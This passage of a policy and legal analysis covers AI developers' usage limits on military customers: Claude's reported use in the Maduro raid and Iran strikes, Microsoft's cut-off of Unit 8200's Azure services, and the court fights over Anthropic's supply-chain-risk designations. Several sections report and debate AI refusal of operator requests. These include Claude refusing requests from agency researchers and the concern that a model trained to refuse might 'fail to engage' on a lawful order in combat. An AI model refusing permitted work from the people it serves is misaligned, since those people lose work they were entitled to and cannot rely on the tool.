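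The official described a question about a raid that had already happened, and Anthropic had no way to switch off a deployed model. The episode is therefore a poor example of the risk that a supplier will withdraw its software during an operation, although commanders do need assurance against that risk. Other developers may still conclude that they could lose the contract if they ask how the military uses their models.

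### Claude in Iran after the order to stop

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hours later, the U.S. military used Claude in an attack on Iran. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed this and said the military was still using Claude after that weekend.

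The military wasn't disobeying Trump's order, although CBS described this as use "despite a government-wide ban". Trump had given the Department and similar agencies six months to phase Claude out, and Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The district court suspended the orders on 26 March but left the Department free to change suppliers.

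Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The military had fewer substitutes. Two weeks before the order, the official who complained about the Maduro raid had admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Defense One's sources, whom CBS cited, thought replacing Claude could take three months or longer.

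The Department hasn't explained exactly how it used Claude in Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Michael told CBS News about more ordinary uses by the Department, such as synthesising documents and making supply chains more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a large military can use the same model for both kinds of work.

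Target identification comes closer to Anthropic's limit on weapons than any use reported in Venezuela. Whether it complied with that limit depends on how officers reviewed the proposed targets, which the reports don't describe.

The two prohibitions were probably still in force during the strikes, because neither Trump nor Hegseth claimed in his order to change the contracts that contained them. The Department was therefore using a model in wartime under limits that Michael had called "just not workable". This is good evidence that the prohibitions allowed a great deal of military work, though it doesn't prove his objection wrong, because the same limits could cause trouble in a different war.

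The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department, may have adopted Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around mid-April that the NSA had begun deploying it. By then the court had suspended Trump's order. The court's description of the deployment doesn't mention which usage terms applied.

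### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft went further than Anthropic by cutting off part of a military customer's service because of how the customer was using it. In August 2025, an investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine found that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service since 2022 (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). The system was reportedly designed to analyse millions of calls a day. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, though The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* notes that some of this may have belonged to other units.

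Israel's defence ministry was subject to Microsoft's standard commercial terms, including its acceptable-use policy and its code of conduct for AI. Microsoft says these terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. As Microsoft describes them, the terms specifically name mass surveillance, so the company didn't have to show that the surveillance was illegal under Israeli law.

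Microsoft had already investigated after employees raised concerns. In May 2025, it announced that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). The company warned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. That doesn't explain why the review missed the phone calls, which were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

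In response to the Guardian's report, Microsoft had the law firm Covington & Burling conduct a second review. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

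Microsoft did this using its own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, without opening any of the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The investigation ended in 2026 with the same findings, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), and nobody working on it examined what the military had stored.

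Customers have good reasons to want a cloud company that doesn't read their data, but such a company can't easily tell a mass surveillance archive from any other large archive. Microsoft had the power to stop the use, but it needed journalists to tell it what was probably happening. If OpenAI's claims are accurate, it should be better able to detect prohibited uses because its classifiers examine what users ask the model to do.

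The cut-off may have done little to reduce the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the military's operational capabilities were unharmed. They had a motive to play down the loss, but other reports are consistent with their account. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the paper published its investigation, and its sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* relays a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that some Israeli defence systems have since moved to Amazon and Google. The ministry was expected to seek renewal of important Microsoft contracts, but on a smaller scale.

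Microsoft also investigated whether its Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its products, according to Globes. The head of that office left in May 2026. The following month, Microsoft promised stronger reviews before it signs national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). It also created an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, which could help with the problem that made the first review fail, because employees may know things about a customer that don't appear in the company's accounts.

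Berger is uneasy about the power Microsoft used. If companies cut off security agencies often, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially foreign ones. He also asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on its cloud should object to the same agency's use of Word or Excel. But he thinks outside limits are needed, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and an agency under pressure may not restrain itself.

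A developer might not be able to do the same to the US government. Microsoft was dealing with a foreign ministry on Microsoft's standard terms. A US developer that cut off the Department would be confronting its own government, and probably its largest potential military customer. Microsoft is now one of the Department's suppliers on classified networks.

### How would anyone learn of a breach?

Officials or journalists' sources brought all of these cases to light. None became public because a vendor's monitoring had caught a violation.

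| Case | Limit | Use | How it became public | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance, 2025 | Anthropic's policy against surveillance | Contractors asked for an exception | Two unnamed officials | Anthropic refused | More hostility within the administration |
| Maduro operation, January 2026 | Anthropic's two prohibitions | Unknown role during the raid | Unnamed sources, then court filings | An Anthropic executive reportedly asked about it | The Department reconsidered the partnership |
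| Iran strikes, from late February 2026 | The same prohibitions, and an order to stop within six months | Reportedly intelligence, target identification and simulations | Unnamed sources | No known intervention by Anthropic | The military kept using Claude |
| Unit 8200, 2022 to 2025 | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Storing and analysing Palestinians' phone calls | Journalists with intelligence sources | Microsoft disabled some services | The data reportedly moved elsewhere |

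The classified agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI make violations harder to discover. If OpenAI's cleared staff noticed that an Army command was profiling Americans, they couldn't lawfully publish the classified details. They could complain to the Department or its inspector general, and the two sides might then fix the problem in private. The public wouldn't know that the command had ever broken the limit.

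Breaches of usage limits can also take years to become public. Unit 8200 reportedly used Azure for about three years before the Guardian published its story. OpenAI signed its classified agreement at the end of February 2026, so by late October it had been running for only eight months.

When the work is secret, the absence of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Department will break one of the limits in its first year, and that any breach on a classified network has a 10% chance of becoming public in that time. If the year passes without a report, the observer should lower the estimate only to about 47%. If a breach had a 90% chance of becoming public, the observer should lower it to about 9%.

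A record with no breaches could also mean that the contract forbids very little. Under the reported terms of xAI's or Google's contract, the Department could profile the people in the analyst's location records, and the developer might have no breach to report.

Outsiders find it just as hard to tell whether the safeguards ever stop anything. An inspector general with access to the logs could publish the number of blocked requests without revealing any operation.

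The same secrecy affects OpenAI's promise that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using its service. The government could classify that agreement, or even its existence. Outsiders might then not learn that these agencies were no longer excluded unless there was a leak or a lawsuit, or OpenAI and the government chose to announce it.

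## What can the government do to a developer that refuses?

If a developer won't accept a lawful-use clause, the government can buy from someone else. The Department can decline to sign, let an agreement expire or end it for convenience. Nobody disputed this in Anthropic's lawsuits. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

The lawsuits were about the further steps officials took in February and March 2026. Officials threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, ordered every agency to stop using it, told military contractors to stop dealing with the company, and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August a district court struck down the orders and one of the designations. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, which is enough to keep Anthropic's products out of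 the Department's supply chain.

The Constitution limits even the government's choice of supplier. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that officials generally can't end a contract because of what the contractor has said on a public issue, although courts weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. At a hearing in the California case, the government's lawyer wouldn't give a yes or no answer when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional. The government can still decline to buy from a developer because it objects to a contract term.

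### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an account of the meeting by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, which the government didn't dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the models were unsafe or compromised. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent the Department, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

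The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It is doubtful that the law could have removed Anthropic's limits. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may normally turn down a priority order if the customer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale" or wants something the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less would be a new product. But Commerce can override these exceptions, and the argument remains untested because the government never carried out its threat to use the law.

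The district court later counted the threat to use the Act against the government. Hegseth would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security to use the Act, but the Department had designated it a danger. Nobody would want to force a suspected saboteur to supply military software, so the two positions are very hard to reconcile if the Department feared sabotage, and easier to reconcile if its real worry was depending on a useful product with unwelcome limits.

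### Two posts and two designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He warned the company to help during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, from selling computing power to Anthropic.

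The formal designations are dated 3 March and rest on two laws:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010, applies only to the Department. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons.
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information technology purchases. The agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but can act immediately if national security urgently requires it. Hegseth invoked that exception.

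Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Under the 2018 Act, a company must bring its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged everything else in the California district court, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

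### Retaliation and due process in California

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same even without the speech.

Lin found that Anthropic's public arguments about surveillance and autonomous weapons were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract under negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. She relied mainly on officials' statements to assess the government's motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it "radical left". In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had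 grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin replied that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone in the Department calling them a security risk, and that the company had received a top-secret facility clearance during that time, after 18 months of vetting. The government had also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that if this was the real fear, accepting the clause wouldn't have protected the company.

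Her second reply is less convincing than her first. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause, and he didn't ask it to stop talking to the press. Her finding is strongest on the two orders posted on social media, because a disagreement over military contracts doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor couldn't use it for work unrelated to the military.

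Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic about its concerns and let it respond before acting. The Fifth Amendment protects a company when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. The government did both when it called Anthropic a security risk and barred it from competing for federal work. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, in which the D.C. Circuit had ruled nine days earlier that the Department should have given a lidar manufacturer notice before listing it as a Chinese military company.

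Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. At a hearing, the company could have shown that this was impossible. The government abandoned the claim in court and argued instead that emergencies sometimes justify acting before a hearing. Lin found no evidence of an emergency, since the Department had already tested the models it was using and could decide when to install new ones.

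### What counts as a supply-chain risk under § 3252

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger of "an adversary" sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding unwanted functions to it or finding another way to "subvert" it. Michael argued that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms would give it an "operational veto". Lin held that the statute deals with covert acts and hacking, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company. Lin wouldn't let the secretary apply the label to suppliers he considered "too arrogant or difficult to 'trust'".

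The Department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees.

Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael told Amodei that they were close to a deal. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates.

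### What Anthropic won and lost

Anthropic won its retaliation and due process claims against nearly all the agencies it had sued. Lin also held that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic and the § 3252 designation exceeded his powers. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban and argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant it literally.

A separate claim concerned agencies that had cut off Claude on Trump's orders. Agencies can impose sanctions only with legal authority. Lin ruled against the Department and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the General Services Administration, but not against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, that had taken only interim steps.

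Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had no power to order a government-wide halt, because the company had mentioned the relevant purchasing statutes only in passing. Her ruling leaves open whether a president with a legitimate reason could lawfully order every agency to stop buying from a company.

The government asked the judge to send the designation back to the Department for correction while leaving it in force. She refused because the problem was more than a procedural mistake, and granted a permanent injunction. The injunction doesn't stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic.

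Lin accepted undisputed evidence that the measures could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had already switched to another model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures in March. However, the § 4713 designation remained in force throughout, so the growth suggests that this designation alone was much less damaging than the full set of measures.

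### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under § 4713

The D.C. Circuit's judges had shown early reluctance to intervene. On 8 April they refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they already treated Anthropic's refusal as what prompted Hegseth's decision. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Department obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

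On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the government, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and interpreted ambiguous parts of the statute in the government's favour because the case involved national security. That interpretation helped the government a great deal, because courts have normally decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

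The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency, evidently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

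Both incidents are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in combat. The refusals came from the commercial model, and if the operation was the capture of Maduro, Anthropic had told the Department it had no objection. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), also criticises the majority for counting Anthropic's disagreement with the government's "AI-first" strategy as a sign of risk.

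The majority's underlying concern is more reasonable. Training can make a model refuse a lawful request, and the Department can't test every situation that might arise in a war. If a model that controls air defences refuses once at the wrong moment, people may die, whatever the developer intended. But every large language model poses this risk, including those the Department bought instead. Anthropic differed in that it openly insisted on two limits.

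### Why the majority didn't require bad intent

The risk defined in Section 4713 is that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, so that the statute covers only hostile acts. Lawyers often read lists this way, so a ban on "knives, swords or other blades" probably doesn't cover lawnmowers.

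The majority held instead that "manipulate" can be neutral. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges noted that the word appears twice in the definition, once for what the supplier does and once for the effect on the product, and doesn't consistently imply bad intent. Training a model not to do certain tasks therefore counted as manipulating it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's definition of the word as "arrange, operate, or control".

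The best support for the majority's reading is the difference in wording between the two statutes. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "subvert" in the older law, but "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer one. Courts usually assume that Congress changes its wording for a reason.

The reading would also make the definition cover almost every software company, because each one arranges and controls the design of its own product. The remaining protection would be the secretary's duty to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. The majority deferred to Hegseth on those findings too.

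Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, thought that § 4713 requires the same malicious intent as § 3252. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. A contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation as a security threat, she warned. (The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition. The summary has probably lost a "not", since that was the majority's position.)

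The majority rejected the constitutional claims as well. On due process, it found that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. The judges accepted that the matter was urgent because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. They also thought an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is uncomfortable, because it would give a company less process the more firmly an official had decided in advance. Lin had rejected the same argument, holding that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

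On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no causal link between the two. It held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that the Department was entitled to do so.

### Can both rulings stand?

The rulings don't conflict on what the statutes mean. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit didn't dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The court held only that § 4713 has no such requirement.

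The rulings are much harder to reconcile on retaliation. Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute, yet Lin found that he was punishing speech and the D.C. Circuit found that he wasn't. They differ partly because Lin judged the designation together with the two social media orders, which contain the most hostile language and the restrictions that are hardest to explain. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the § 4713 decision, which is easier to explain as a response to the failed negotiations. The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit on this point because it tied the designation to the clause. But Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the risk, so it is hard to accept that speech played no part.

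### What is still in force?

The surviving § 4713 designation lets the Department keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Suppose a company builds radar for the Air Force and uses Claude to write the radar's software, answer customers' emails and run its payroll. Under Hegseth's post, the company would have had to stop all three uses. Under the designation, the Department can make it stop using Claude for the radar software. The company should still be able to use Claude to answer civilian customers' emails. Payroll is less clear because the same staff may work on military and civilian projects. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects such administrative uses to need case-by-case assessment.

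The Department has not made fully clear how far the designation extends. According to Steptoe, as of 19 October it had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, a step necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. It had also suggested that contractors cannot use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, which may go beyond the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active compliance requirement.

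| Measure | Position in mid-November 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Always lawful, unless the aim is to punish speech | The Department doesn't have to buy Claude |
| Defense Production Act | Threatened but never used | None |
| Trump's order to all agencies | A permanent injunction stops agencies from carrying it out | Civilian agencies may use Claude but don't have to |
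| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Unlawful; the government concedes it had no statutory basis | Contractors may deal with Anthropic outside their work for the Department |
| § 3252 designation | Struck down | None |
| § 4713 designation | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing | The Department can exclude Anthropic's products from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

Hegseth's designation doesn't cover civilian agencies, but § 4713 gives their heads the same power. Another agency could now designate Anthropic, or a different developer, by following the reasoning the D.C. Circuit approved. It would need its own findings, and to designate Anthropic, it would also have to comply with the California injunction.

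### The rehearing petition and the other appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice requirements, that the majority ignored clear evidence of retaliation, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process. *Hesai* is probably one of those decisions, because Anthropic sent the judges a letter about new legal authorities the day after the *Hesai* ruling.

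Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, opposed it and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not yet decided.

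Such petitions rarely succeed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issues. The government's claim that little is at stake is hard to accept, since the majority's definition could apply to almost any technology supplier. Challenges under § 4713 all go to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can interpret the definition differently. If the petition fails, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

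The California case could also change. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal her final ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). National Law Review, writing after the September decision, found no further action in the case. The government normally has 60 days from final judgment to appeal, so the deadline may not have passed by then.

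### Is asking for a limit now a security risk?

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department may exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term it considers essential, and that a developer's willingness to enforce its limits is evidence of risk. Lin wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms, but she was interpreting § 3252, and an official who wants to exclude a developer can use § 4713 instead.

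The threat of designation affects negotiations even if the Department never designates another company. A hypothetical developer might earn $200 million a year from the Department and $5 billion from companies that also do military work. If the Department can only buy elsewhere, refusing its terms costs the developer $200 million. A ban like the one in Hegseth's post would put the whole $5.2 billion at risk. The California ruling removed most of that threat, and the surviving kind of designation covers only work for the Department. If $500 million of the $5 billion comes from that work, refusal could still cost the developer $700 million, more than three times the value of its own contract.

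The consequences also depend on when a developer asks for a limit. If it asks before its first sale, the Department can turn it down without much consequence, because the Department doesn't yet depend on its model. Anthropic had much more at stake because Claude was already part of military systems and contractors' products. A developer that signs a lawful-use clause now and asks for a new limit in two years would be in a similar position.

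The ruling also gives a developer more reason to keep quiet about a suspected breach, because the D.C. Circuit treated a dispute over one operation as grounds for doubting the supplier.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to limits that the Department has accepted. If OpenAI controls its classifiers as it says it does, it could block a request during an operation. If "manipulate" means "arrange, operate, or control", a classifier fits the definition at least as well as training does. The Department would find it awkward to describe an arrangement it had agreed to as a threat, but it had also worked with Anthropic's limits for a long time.

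The case for giving the Department this power is that an army can't rely on a tool if somebody else decides which lawful orders it will follow. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty this creates, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His argument is a good reason not to buy Claude for a missile battery but a weaker reason for a designation, because the Department could refuse to install the model or add a term to a particular contract forbidding the contractor to use it. The government told Lin that its ordinary powers don't deal adequately with subcontractors. That may be a problem, but Michael's memorandum didn't mention it, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict contractors' hiring of excluded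 companies.

Anthropic warns in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Trade associations had told Lin much the same, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures could discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. It is too early to measure the effect. Seven companies besides OpenAI had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks by 1 May, but some would have accepted it anyway, and xAI did so before the ultimatum. OpenAI obtained its additional sentences on domestic surveillance on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post, so the Department was still willing to grant limits to a company that had accepted the clause.

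Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that the ruling could reach well beyond AI. The firm asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, and whether a cloud company would be one if it threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. The logistics example is unlikely because § 4713 concerns information technology, but the cloud example fits the majority's definition fairly well.

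Using the power has drawbacks for the Department. It has to make written findings and notify Congress, and each designation leaves it with fewer suppliers and makes it more dependent on those that remain. It may also have to keep using the excluded product for months, as it did with Claude in Iran. A designation, like a threat to cancel a contract, works best against a developer the Department can already replace.

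## What would make a limit binding, and who should set it?

The fight over Anthropic's designation was partly about whether a software company should limit the military at all. A developer that wants a binding limit needs to justify its authority to set one as well as draft it well, because an official who rejects that authority will reject even a well-written clause.

### The argument for leaving it to the government

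Hegseth, Michael and the America First Policy Institute think officials should decide how the military uses AI because officials, unlike companies, answer to voters. Thayer, of the institute, objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In a post quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey the company's terms of service "instead of our Constitution".

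The Constitution doesn't require the military to keep every lawful option open. Officials give up lawful options whenever they sign a software licence that caps the number of users. An official has to agree to a limit before it becomes part of a contract, and a later administration that disagrees can usually cancel the contract. "Veto" is a fair word for a classifier that blocks an approved request, but not for a promise the developer has no technical way to enforce.

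Thayer's argument would be much stronger if every leading developer refused the same use. Officials would then have nobody else to buy from, and a few companies would have made national policy without anyone voting for it. In 2026, however, eight companies accepted "lawful operational use".

His argument also supports Congress more than the Department. He wants "those most accountable to the American people" to define the terms of war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Hegseth set the lawful-use policy by memorandum, and the Department keeps most of the contracts secret, so voters can't hold anyone to account for uses they never hear about.

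The institute also argued in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates a risk for commanders even if it means no harm. That is true, but much of the risk comes from depending on one supplier, whatever its usage limits. Harris and Cho describe an interruption that began with the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer. It restored them only after Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. A second supplier would protect the military from that kind of interruption as well as from a vendor's objections.

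### The argument for letting developers refuse

Anthropic defends its weapons limit by arguing that a seller may rule out tasks its product can't perform safely. A manufacturer can rate a crane for ten tonnes without taking control of the building site. A December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Harris and Cho, offers some outside support for caution. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though it was testing the models' safeguards rather than their judgment in combat.

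A limit based on reliability should lapse once the model is reliable enough. The Department knows more than any developer about battlefield conditions, so the two sides could agree on a reliability test and write it into the contract.

Concerns about reliability do not support the limit on surveillance, since current models may be quite good at profiling people. Anthropic instead justifies that limit by arguing that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A company is free to make that judgment and decline the work, but it has no special expertise on rights.

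In the TechNet brief, trade associations wrote that the government has relied for decades on commercial contracting practices to get modern technology. They argued that companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk if an agency can turn a dispute over terms into a security finding. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, was also worried about losing suppliers. He wanted Nvidia, Anthropic and the other American companies all "in our toolbox", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*.

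Contracts can also set limits that Congress has not. OpenAI obtained its ban on tracking Americans with purchased data within days, while bills on the same subject have been pending since June. But a contract covers only one developer's models. If OpenAI's terms forbid the analyst's job, the Department can run the same location records through Grok. The developer can also agree to drop the limit later, and the public may never find out.

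Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Axios that congressional attention hadn't kept up with the military's deepening ties to privately built AI. He wants more transparency about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon. That transparency would help answer the strongest objection to private limits, that nobody outside the negotiation can judge them. A contractual limit is easiest to defend if it is narrow and public, and gives way once Congress legislates on the subject.

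### What a developer should ask for

If a developer could write its own surveillance clause, the clause might read: "The Department will not use the system to track or profile people in the United States, whether or not the law permits it and however the Department obtained the data, unless a court has ordered it."

This named prohibition avoids the qualifiers in OpenAI's and Google's agreements, and it clearly covers the analyst's job. The Department might refuse because a flat ban would also block uses that nobody objects to, such as finding a kidnapped soldier through her phone. The two sides should list the exceptions before signing, as Anthropic was willing to do for missile defence.

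If a contract refers to an outside policy, it should specify a fixed version and allow only stricter replacements, so that the Department can't loosen the limit by rewriting a directive. The Department could reasonably object that officers would then have to follow the 2023 rules with one company's model and the current rules with another's.

The contract should also say that the prohibition takes precedence over the lawful-use permission, the work description and any later order, so that a general permission or standard clause can't override the limit. An agency that buys from dozens of vendors may refuse such terms, because its staff would have to check a different list of forbidden uses for each model.

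A developer also needs a way to discover breaches. The contract could require the Department to log every request and let an auditor with a security clearance read a sample. The auditor, perhaps from the inspector general's office, would tell the developer only whether users had kept to the limit.

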